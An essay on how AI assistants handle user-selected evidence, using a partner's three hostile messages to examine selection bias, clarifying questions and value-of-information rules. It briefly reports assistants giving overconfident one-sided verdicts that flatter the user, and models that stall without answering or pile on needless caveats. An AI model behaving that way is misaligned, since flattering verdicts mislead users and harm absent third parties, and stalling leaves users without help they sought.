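# How an AI assistant should respond when users choose which evidence it sees

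## When the user decides what the assistant sees

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to judge disputes, interpret symptoms, assess legal claims and explain photographs. In most of these conversations, the assistant's only information about the situation is what the person has typed, pasted or uploaded. The person may have left out something that would change the right answer, whether on purpose or not.

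A user might paste in three hostile messages from a partner and ask whether the partner is abusive. This is an ordinary request. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that roughly 6% of Claude conversations seek personal guidance, and the Irish magazine Image described people pasting in long strings of messages for analysis.

A wrong answer can harm the user or the absent partner. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to coercive control, describes such control as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting, and notes that survivors now take their situations to chatbots. A reply that dismisses the messages could help keep someone in danger. For Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, reporters talked to more than a dozen people who say chatbots played a key role in the end of their relationships. Several said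 a spouse had suddenly accused them of abuse. Most of these people were in the middle of a divorce, so their stories are also one-sided and are poor evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong.

Three messages cannot establish a sustained pattern, but they cannot rule one out either, because a partner can use polite language to demand to know someone's location at all times.

### What reaches the model

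An assistant's language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so three messages of twenty words each come to about eighty tokens. The model generates its reply one token at a time, using what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and the text in its context window. What it learned may include a lot about abusive relationships in general but almost certainly includes nothing about this partner. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can reference when generating a response.

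When a user sends a screenshot, the software divides it into small squares and converts them into units the model can process alongside words. The squares measure 28 pixels a side for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and 32 for many models in OpenAI's developer guide. Both companies may shrink a large picture first, which can make small print harder to read. Claude receives none of the file's metadata (the record of when, where and on what device someone made it), and OpenAI's models do not process it. A screenshot of three messages therefore shows the model only those three, without the ones above and below them.

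The assistant has three messages because the user pasted three, not because it lacks room for more. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Tens of thousands of short messages would fit.

### Three kinds of gap

*User-selected evidence* is material that the assistant sees only because the user chose to supply it. It can fall short in three ways that need different remedies.

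The user may have picked some items and left out others. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman says of an ex-partner who consulted ChatGPT about their relationship, "He would only tell it the bad things." This isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone upset by three messages will paste those three and probably won't think to add the thirty about groceries.

The evidence may also be badly captured. For example, a photograph of a rash may be blurred, or a screenshot may stop one line too early. Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes with low-quality, rotated or very small images, and advises against cropping out key visual context just to enlarge the text. A second photograph often fixes the problem. The assistant can't always tell bad capture from selection, because an accidental crop can look the same as a deliberate one.

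Users sometimes leave out evidence because they don't know it matters. A *material fact* is one that would change the right answer, and a request that lacks at least one material fact is an *underspecified query*. For example, Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve someone without a lawyer. They cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained that such people omit material information or bury the important facts in a long narrative. They also cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the lay people did worse at reporting the legally relevant details. A tenant who leaves out the date of an eviction notice may not know that the date matters. The assistant can often solve this problem by asking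 a question, if it knows what to ask.

User-selected evidence can mislead even when every item is genuine, so it is a separate problem from fabricated evidence, such as forged messages and generated photographs. Fabricated evidence also calls for different tools, since Anthropic states that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. The three messages discussed below are real.

### Why the selection rule matters

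In this example, half of one possible partner's messages are hostile, compared with a tenth of another's. There are 40 messages in all, and each is hostile or not independently of the rest.

If the user drew three messages at random, the chance that all three are hostile is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the first partner and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the second. The messages would then favour the first hypothesis by 125 to 1, and someone who started at even odds would end up more than 99% sure of it.

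If the user instead picked the worst three of the 40 messages, all three will be hostile whenever the 40 include at least three hostile ones. That is practically certain for the first partner (about 1.00). For the second, the chances of finding none, one or two hostile messages among the 40 are 0.015, 0.066 and 0.142, which leaves about 0.78 for three or more. The ratio is now about 1.3 to 1, so a 50% probability rises only to 56%.

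The words on the screen are the same in both cases, but the *selection rule* differs. The selection rule is how the user picked the shown items from all the items that exist. A reader who treats picked messages as a fair sample gets 125, when the correct answer is 1.3. This error is called selection neglect.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. If the speaker decided beforehand to report only those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

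Grünwald and Halpern treat this problem formally in *Updating Probabilities*. Being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true. Taking a report at face value gives the right answer only if the chance of receiving that report is the same in every possible situation in which it would be true. Drawing three messages at random meets this condition, since the draw is equally likely to land on these three whatever the other 37 contain. Picking the worst three does not, because the chance of seeing these three then depends on what the others contain. If these are the only hostile messages, the user is certain to show them. If twenty are equally hostile and the user picks among them at random, the chance of showing exactly these three is 1 in 1,140.

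Under the worst-three rule, a great deal turns on how many messages the user had to choose from.

| Messages in all | Chance of at least three hostile, first partner | Same, second partner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 125 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.070 | 13 to 1 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.0 to 1 |

An assistant will seldom know how the user chose the messages, but that uncertainty does not restore the ratio of 125 to 1. Suppose that, for either partner, there is a 90% chance that the user drew the messages at random and a 10% chance that the user picked the worst of 40. The ratio is still only 2.7 to 1. A random draw from the milder partner's messages almost never produces three hostile ones, so if three do appear, it is much more likely that the user picked them.

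Independence is a strong assumption, because hostile messages tend to come in bursts, during a quarrel or a bad week. At the extreme, either all 40 messages are hostile or none are, and both selection rules give 5 to 1. Real correspondence lies somewhere between that and the coin tosses, so the contrast between 125 and 1.3 probably exaggerates the difference.

The other caution is that the calculation uses the number of hostile messages but not their content. Suppose a dangerous partner writes a death threat in one message out of 20, and a merely bad-tempered partner does so in one out of 1,000. The chance that 40 messages include a threat is then 0.87 for the dangerous partner and 0.04 for the other, a ratio of about 22 to 1, even though the user went looking for the worst messages. Picking the worst items destroys most of the evidence about how often something happens, but much less of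 the evidence that a rare and serious thing happened at all.

### The assistant and the human adviser

Human advisers also often start with one side of a story. A doctor hears the patient's version first, and a therapist who treats one spouse may never meet the other. But advisers have ways to learn more. The doctor can examine the patient, order a blood test or call the pharmacy. A mediator hears the other party. Courts also hear both sides, on the theory, as Yudkowsky puts it, that two biased humans are easier to find than one unbiased one. A lawyer draws the relevant facts out of a client's muddled account, which is a large part of what Lou and Shin call lawyering, as distinct from legal reasoning.

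An assistant in a chat window can also ask questions, but the answers come from the same person who chose the evidence, which is a serious handicap when the subject is a quarrel. Faith Drew, a family therapist interviewed for Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), saw some value in bringing a third party, whether a friend or a bot, into a couple's troubles. She warned that it goes wrong when one partner seeks answers alone and loses sight of the other. Anthropic's list of Claude's failures includes agreeing, from a one-sided account, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user.

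But Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. An assistant that refers these users elsewhere may leave them without help.

Newer products loosen some of these limits. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that users in the United States have been able to connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT since July 2026. This could reveal a prescription the patient didn't think to mention, though the user still decides what to connect. Google's Gemini can also call businesses, and TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported that owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone could test the feature. Blake's *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (2026) lists checking opening hours, asking about stock, getting quotes and making bookings, which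 are different from calling a user's partner to hear the other side of a quarrel.

Memory helps less than one might expect. An assistant with memory writes notes during one conversation and reads them at the start of the next, so it may learn from them that the user described the same partner as kind last month. This is useful, but if the user complained every time, the notes are only a longer account from one side.

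Web search gives the assistant material the user didn't supply, but a ranking algorithm partly determines what it sees. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) found that unrepresentative sets of documents, chosen outside the model, could sway a model's decisions, and that a warning about biased ranking did not reliably help across seven model families.

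On the whole, these tools help the patient more than the couple. The patient's medical record exists independently of today's complaint, and the assistant can fetch it through a connection, but it usually has no such source for the absent partner's account.

### Four responses

With three messages and a question in front of it, an assistant has four broad options, and it can combine them.

- It can answer and add a *stated limit*, a sentence naming something specific it has not seen and how that could change the answer, or give a *conditional answer*, which sets out what follows if a missing fact is one way and what follows if it is another.
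- It can put a *clarifying question*, one meant to obtain a missing fact, before or while it answers: how many messages there were that month, say, or whether the user is afraid of the partner.
- It can choose *abstention*, declining to give a verdict on the partner because the evidence is insufficient, while still helping with what the user might do next.
- It can treat the selection itself as evidence, and reason from the likelihood that a user with a whole correspondence to choose from would show these three messages.

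## The case for answering and saying what was not seen

An assistant that answers and says what it has not seen gives the user something to act on right away. It also tells the user which missing fact matters, and often the user already knows that fact. Someone who reads that the answer depends on whether they are afraid of their partner can work out the rest alone, without telling a company's software anything more. A clarifying question could bring out the same fact, but the user would have to reply before getting an answer.

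Many users also have nobody better to ask. Anthropic found that people ask Claude about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, and that only 22% of those who sought guidance mentioned having looked for support elsewhere. Some of the others surely had friends or doctors they didn't mention. But a user who has no one else and must decide tonight whether to go home will have to decide even if the assistant doesn't answer.

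The missing fact often makes no difference to what the user should do. A tenant with an eviction notice should look for a deadline, attend any hearing and call a legal aid office, whatever the date on the notice, so an assistant that waits to learn the date is holding back useful advice. Whether a fact matters depends on the question. An assistant can't tell from three hostile messages whether a partner is abusive, but it can say that the messages are cruel, that the user has reason to be upset, and that domestic violence services talk to people who aren't sure whether they are being abused.

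Less advice holds in every case than one might think. Even "Keep screenshots of the messages" could endanger a user whose controlling partner checks their phone.

### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

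Later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec covered missing information in more detail. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines of February 2025. Under the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant in conversation should by default attempt the request and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. As a rule of thumb, it should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. That rule excludes most disclaimers, since a warning that appears under every answer gives the user no reason to treat this one differently. Guidelines were also the weakest level of instruction in the document, and a user could override them through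 context, without an explicit request.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified what a model should do with false or unsupported premises. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in that version includes truthfulness about what the model is uncertain of. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the new text, reports that the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when the context is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. One example in the Spec is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details change.

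Under the October text, the model can also raise overlooked considerations, but it cannot treat a guess about the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in a review, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and adds that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, which amounts to giving a conditional answer. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The bank details example is arguably one of these. A quarrel seen from one side is harder, because asking the user may not settle it.

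Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which the company uses in training. The January 2026 version says Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". It notes that Claude, unlike a human professional, often can't verify who it is talking to or understand the broader situation, so it may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. But it counts "adding needless caveats" among the failures of an over-cautious assistant.

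For claims that Claude can't check, the constitution proposes imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. This is a good argument for giving a conditional answer about the three messages. Some people who paste in such messages live with someone dangerous, others have had one terrible week, and a few are the more hostile partner. A flat "yes" would be wrong for the last two groups, but a flat "no" to the first would probably do more harm. A reply that explains how to tell these cases apart would be useful to most of these people.

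These documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour falls short of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Anthropic's own study also found that Claude gave overconfident verdicts on one-sided accounts.

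### How psychologists handle a person they have not examined

Human professionals faced this problem long before chatbots did. Standard 9.01(a) of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires psychologists to base their opinions on information and techniques sufficient to support them. Under part (b), they give opinions about an individual's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If an examination isn't practical despite reasonable efforts, they document those efforts, "clarify the probable impact of their limited information" on the reliability and validity of the opinion, and limit their conclusions accordingly. Under part (c), when they do work such as reviewing records and the opinion doesn't require an examination, they explain that none was needed and name their sources.

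So the code allows an opinion on incomplete evidence, which supports answering. But it requires more than a caveat at the end of a reply. The psychologist has to explain how the gap affects the opinion and limit the opinion to what the evidence supports. A psychologist who has read three messages could say that they are contemptuous, but couldn't call their author a narcissist, even with a caveat, because that would be an opinion about the character of someone the psychologist has never met.

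The parallel is imperfect. An assistant in a chat window can't examine the partner at all, so "despite reasonable efforts" would apply mainly to efforts to learn more from the user. Read strictly, the phrase favours asking at least one question before giving an opinion. Unlike an assistant, a psychologist can also lose a licence. An assistant could more usefully borrow the standard's order of work, which is to let the limits of the evidence shape a conclusion before stating it.

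### One request answered four ways

Suppose that in the three messages the partner calls the user useless, demands to know where the user was last night, and tells the user not to bother coming home. The user asks, "Is my partner abusive?"

An assistant giving a flat verdict might say, "Yes. This is emotional abuse, and you should think about leaving." That answer is quick, clear and, for some users, correct, but the assistant is judging the whole relationship from three messages the user chose.

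With a boilerplate disclaimer, the answer becomes "Yes. This is emotional abuse, and you should think about leaving. I'm an AI and can't replace a professional, so consider speaking to a counsellor." The disclaimer is true, but it would be equally true after an answer to any other question. The user doesn't learn why this verdict might be wrong, and the verdict is as strong as before.

Saying specifically what was not seen can change the verdict as well as add to it. An assistant shown three messages from a user's partner might say, "These messages are demeaning, and the demand to know where you were is a warning sign. But I've seen only three messages, and I don't know how often this happens or what your partner does when you say no. If your partner regularly punishes you for saying no, I'd be much more worried."

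A conditional answer also gives advice for each case: "If you're afraid of how your partner will react, or you've stopped seeing people to avoid messages like these, I'd treat this as abuse and contact a domestic violence service, even if your partner is often kind. If this came out of one quarrel and you feel free to disagree and go where you like, the messages are still cruel, and I'd tell your partner so once you have both calmed down."

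The last two replies are longer and harder to take in for a user who may be crying, but they direct the user to facts that the user can check. The user has seen whether there is fear, how often the behavior happens and what follows a refusal. "I don't know your partner's intentions" would also be specific, but the user doesn't know them either.

The missing fact must also be material, and the reply should say how it would change the answer. An assistant shouldn't write "I haven't seen your partner's kind messages," even if it's true, because kind messages don't rule out abuse and a frightened user might take the sentence as a reason to stay. If the reply includes a condition, it's better for the condition to describe something that happened than to contain the verdict. "If your partner is controlling, this is abuse" returns the question to someone who asked because they couldn't answer it.

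One or two limits are usually enough. A list of everything absent from three messages would include most of two people's lives.

### Whether readers take any notice

The main objection is that people remember "this is emotional abuse" and skip the rest. If so, stating the limit does more to ease the developer's conscience than to protect the absent partner. This matters because a UK AI Security Institute study, cited by Anthropic, found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance even when a lot depends on it.

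Experiments give the objection partial support. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, seemingly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So readers notice caveats, but how much they notice can depend on small differences in wording.

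Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Their participants relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers contained markers of certainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. These findings suggest that stated limits help when their wording tracks real uncertainty, but that a long, careful reply may look authoritative simply because it is long.

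People can also come to trust the assistant less without getting better at trusting it at the right times. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and visual estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind reliance, including a disclaimer. People relied less on bad advice, but the interventions generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

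An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose 100 people receive and follow a verdict with no caveats, which is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. Answering is then better than silence as long as being misled is less than four times as bad as being helped is good. If a general disclaimer makes a random half of the readers ignore the reply, 40 are helped and 10 are misled. The threshold is still four, and the effect is the same as refusing to answer half the users. But if the reply states a specific limit that lets half of the 20 see that the verdict doesn't fit them, and the 80 still follow it, then 80 are helped and 10 are misled, and the threshold rises to eight.

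None of these four experiments tested that last case. They used questions with a known right answer, and their warnings were mostly about how sure or reliable the model was. A general warning such as "I'm not sure" gives readers a reason to discount the whole reply. If they read "I haven't seen what happens when you say no" instead, they know what to check, and those given a wrong verdict are the most likely to find something. There is good reason to expect the specific sentence to work better, but this is an inference from the weakness of general warnings and should be tested directly.

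General warnings are disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. OpenAI advertised its 3 March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, partly for reducing unnecessary caveats, and said the update reflected user feedback. Users have lost little if the missing sentences were boilerplate, but training against caveats in general could also remove the specific ones, which look much the same to an annoyed reader.

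The conditional answer is the best reply to the objection, because even a hurried reader has to decide which condition applies before getting any advice. But the user who chose the three messages also makes that decision, and may be just as selective in making it. Someone who wants to leave can decide that an ordinary quarrel frightened them, and someone who has spent years explaining away a partner's behaviour can decide again that it was only a bad week.

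## The case for asking before judging

When an assistant gives a conditional answer, the user must decide alone which condition applies. If the assistant asks first, it learns the missing fact before giving advice and can follow up on a reply that doesn't fit the rest of the user's account.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that "a model should not answer before it knows enough." By "enough" they mean that every possibility consistent with the known facts leads to the same answer. Their example is a 35-year-old with pain somewhere in the upper limb. The model asks where the pain is worst (the hand), whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no), and whether moving a finger brings a painful click or catch (yes) before it names the likely diagnosis, trigger finger. They don't accept an earlier answer even if it is right, because it may be a guess.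 On one medical test, a mid-sized model answered correctly in 60–70% of cases from the incomplete opening information alone, but gave a wrong answer for about a third of the patients.

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose by answering early. They cut 1,035 written cases into pieces, showed the pieces to 11 models one at a time, and told each model to wait until it had seen enough. More than 55% of the answers came within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, the first answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were right 77% of the time. When the researchers held back the question until the model had seen the whole case, it was right 95% of the time. But a model can also wait too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that waited longest, never gave a final answer in 22% of the cases in that set. The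 models received the facts without having to ask for them, so the results show how much having the facts improves accuracy, but not how well a model would obtain them.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, argue for *proactive critical thinking*, in which a model spots a gap in a request and also helps the user fill it. A model that merely rejects a flawed request "relies on users to independently identify and rectify gaps in their queries". In their example, a shopper wants 16 glasses, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, and the question omits the full price. One model assumes $10 and answers $128. Another says that it can't answer. A third asks for the price, learns that it is $5, and answers $64.

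Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,368 school mathematics problems, after removing one fact from each. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solved 56% of them when it could ask questions, compared with 92% of ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning raised the 56% to 82%.

Asking about a quarrel is harder than asking about the price of a glass, which is a single number that the shopper has no reason to distort. After fifty questions about the partner who sent the three hostile messages, more than one reading of the relationship might still fit the answers, so an assistant that strictly followed Huang and colleagues' definition might never answer. The assistant needs a rule for when to stop asking as well as when to start.

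### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory has such a rule: ask when the *value of information*, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the decision, exceeds the cost of the question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with using expected utility in 2000 to choose between acting on a request and asking about it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language models. In slightly simplified notation, it has three lines:

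V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b′) − V(b)

Ask q if VoI(q) − c > 0

- θ is a way things might really be, such as "this is an emergency", and b(θ) is the probability the assistant gives it.
- a is a piece of advice, and U(θ, a) is how well that advice turns out if θ is true.
- V(b) is therefore the expected result of the best advice the assistant could give now. The sum runs over every θ.
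- q is a possible question, y is a possible reply, and p(y) is the chance of getting that reply. The sum in the second line runs over the replies.
- b′ is the assistant's revised set of probabilities after the reply, so V(b′) is the expected result of the best advice it could give then.
- c is the cost of the question to the user.

If several questions pass the test, the assistant asks the one with the largest surplus, revises its probabilities and runs the test again.

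For example, a user might describe a symptom that is an emergency 5% of the time. We can assign invented harm scores of 100 to false reassurance, 10 to a needless emergency visit, and 0 to correct advice. Reassuring everyone then causes an average harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and sending everyone to hospital causes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the assistant doesn't ask a question first, reassurance is the better policy.

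Now suppose that one question, which costs 1, would settle whether it is an emergency. The assistant would then always give the right advice, so the value of information is 5 and the total cost falls to 1. If half of users can't answer, the assistant still has to reassure them at an average cost of 5, and the total is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. That is still better than not asking, and asking remains worthwhile as long as more than one user in five can answer. (This assumes that people who can't answer are no more likely than the rest to be having an emergency.)

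| Policy | Average cost if false reassurance costs 100 | Average cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure everyone | 5 | 0.5 |
| Send everyone to hospital | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Ask, and everyone can answer | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, and half can answer | 3.5 | 1.25 |

If the penalty for false reassurance is only 10, the assistant should answer at once. Asking a question adds a penalty of 1, and even a perfect reply could reduce the expected penalty by no more than 0.5.

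In both columns, the assistant is 95% sure that there is no emergency, so a rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" treats them the same. Dong and colleagues make this argument against confidence thresholds. They had models guess one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from real patients' chats for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, their method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

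In 18 of 20 combinations of task and question penalty, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative. It did worse when the penalty for asking was very high. At the highest penalty tested for Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering immediately scored 0 and the method scored −0.96, because it still asked too many questions.

They also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. Errors in these probabilities can lead the formula to the wrong decision. In the worked example, a model that estimated the chance of an emergency at 0.5% instead of 5% would calculate an expected cost of 0.5 for reassurance, skip the question and reassure everyone.

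### Estimating the value with a language model

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the language model produces the whole value-of-information calculation itself, including the possibilities and their probabilities, because assistants aren't given these in advance. One of its examples is the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions.

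1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the estimated value of answering now.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it plays the user and writes the reply it would expect under each guess.
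4. After each imagined reply, the model revises its guesses and weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average over the replies is the estimated value of answering after the question.
5. The program subtracts the cost, which depends on length. In the main comparison, messages are free up to 100 words for the user to read and 50 to write, and the cost rises to 1 at twice those lengths.
6. If the best question still comes out ahead, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it answers.

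Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the user means the 1947 film and a 0.4 probability that they mean the remake. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, answering "Edmund Gwenn" now has an expected score of 0.6, because it is right only for the 1947 film. Asking "Which version?" first leads to a right answer either way, for a score of 1. The value of information is therefore 0.4, before subtracting for the inconvenience of asking.

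The researchers tested the method on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, direct answers scored 0.49. The method scored 0.54 with about two questions per conversation under its tightest word budget. A standard prompt that tells the model to reason before each move also scored 0.54, but with nearly four questions. Sampling that prompt 20 times at each step and picking the best result scored 0.56, but used seven times as much computation. These gains are modest, but there was little room for improvement, since the same model scored only 0.62 when given the right answer to rephrase.

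With GPT-5.4-mini, the method beat every version of the reasoning prompt. Two rival methods, which ask questions to reduce uncertainty even if that wouldn't improve the answer, performed nearly as well but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Having the model reason for longer didn't help it decide when to ask, and above the low reasoning setting it asked very few questions.

In a second test, an assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed a version that always asked by about six percentage points.

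One result favours answering over asking. Without asking anything, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to list every version of the film and who played Santa in each. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers outscored all the methods that asked questions, although the grading favoured long answers because it didn't penalise length. Still, a conditional answer can make a question unnecessary when there are only a few possibilities and each takes a line to cover, as with the three films. The possible histories of a relationship are harder to cover in a short list.

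The method has not yet been tested with real users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's verdict on an answer in 72 of 89 conversations, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user was dissatisfied. The simulated user was harder to satisfy than people are, which probably makes clarification look more necessary than it is. Encouragingly, the method still worked when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." But neither test covers people who answer readily but selectively, as someone might when asked about a partner.

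### What a question can cost

A word budget captures only a small part of the burden a question can place on the user. Most obviously, it leaves out delay and irritation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that deliberate obstacles, such as a timer that locks the user out, raised effort and frustration compared with ordinary ChatGPT, especially when the obstacles seemed out of proportion. Those obstacles weren't clarifying questions, though, and people seem to mind questions less.

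In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to bring their own health questions to two Google prototypes. Eight preferred the one that asked questions for four turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In a later trial, 130 people used both an ordinary assistant and one that sought context, and found the second more helpful and better tailored to them. But when comparing the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time. Study volunteers may also be more patient than someone with a worrying symptom.

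Huang and colleagues found that models usually did better when they asked one question at a time, choosing each after reading the previous reply, than when they asked the same number of questions all at once. Putting all the questions in one message could still save time.

Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing each recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement the user had stated, such as a one-week limit for installing a lock that would take two. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among the others, and spent 55 seconds reading instead of 81. They were more likely to miss faults in the parts of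 a recommendation that the questions had addressed.

Yet the participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. Satisfaction ratings would therefore miss this cost, and users could likewise trust a verdict on a partner more than it deserves. Even after asking two good questions, the assistant has only one side of the story. It should say so in its verdict and state what the questions didn't settle.

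Privacy is a further objection, since the most useful question is often the most intrusive. Dong and colleagues say that users should be free to decline a question and go ahead without it. They also call for data minimisation, which *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines as collecting only the personal information that a stated purpose requires. The value-of-information rule already prevents some unnecessary collection, because a question has no value, and the assistant shouldn't ask it, if the advice would be the same whatever the user replied. An assistant that will recommend a domestic violence service regardless doesn't need to ask for the partner's name or medical history. When a sensitive fact would change the advice, c should be higher, and a conditional answer lets users apply the fact without disclosing it.

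A leading question can produce weak evidence. Someone upset by three hostile messages may well say yes to "Does your partner try to control you?" Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people with a controlling partner would say yes, but so would 60% of everyone else. A yes then multiplies the odds that the partner is controlling by only 1.5. If a neutral question such as "What happens when you say no?" drew a worrying reply from 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, that reply would multiply the odds by 9. An assistant should therefore consider how a question was worded when weighing the answer.

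Dong and colleagues restrict their method to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because a computer can easily list the possible replies. Open questions are less likely to suggest an answer to the user, but it is harder to estimate how useful they will be.

In an emergency, the assistant should give advice before asking questions. If someone reports crushing chest pain, it should tell them to call an ambulance now before asking about their medical history. In the worked example, asking a question adds a loss of 1. Once the chance of an emergency passes 90%, sending the user straight to hospital has an average loss below 1, so even a perfect question isn't worth asking. The threshold is lower when delay causes harm. At even odds, sending everyone to hospital has an average loss of 5. If waiting for the reply adds 20 to the loss from each real emergency, asking first has an average loss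 of 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.

### Answering provisionally and asking in the same turn

An assistant can sometimes answer and ask in the same reply. It can give the advice that is safe on present evidence, mark it as provisional, and ask for the fact most likely to change it. To the user with three hostile messages, it might hold off on judging the partner and write: "These messages are demeaning. If you feel unsafe tonight, a domestic violence service can help you work out what to do. What usually happens when you say no to your partner?" The first two sentences hold whatever the user replies, and a user who never replies still has them.

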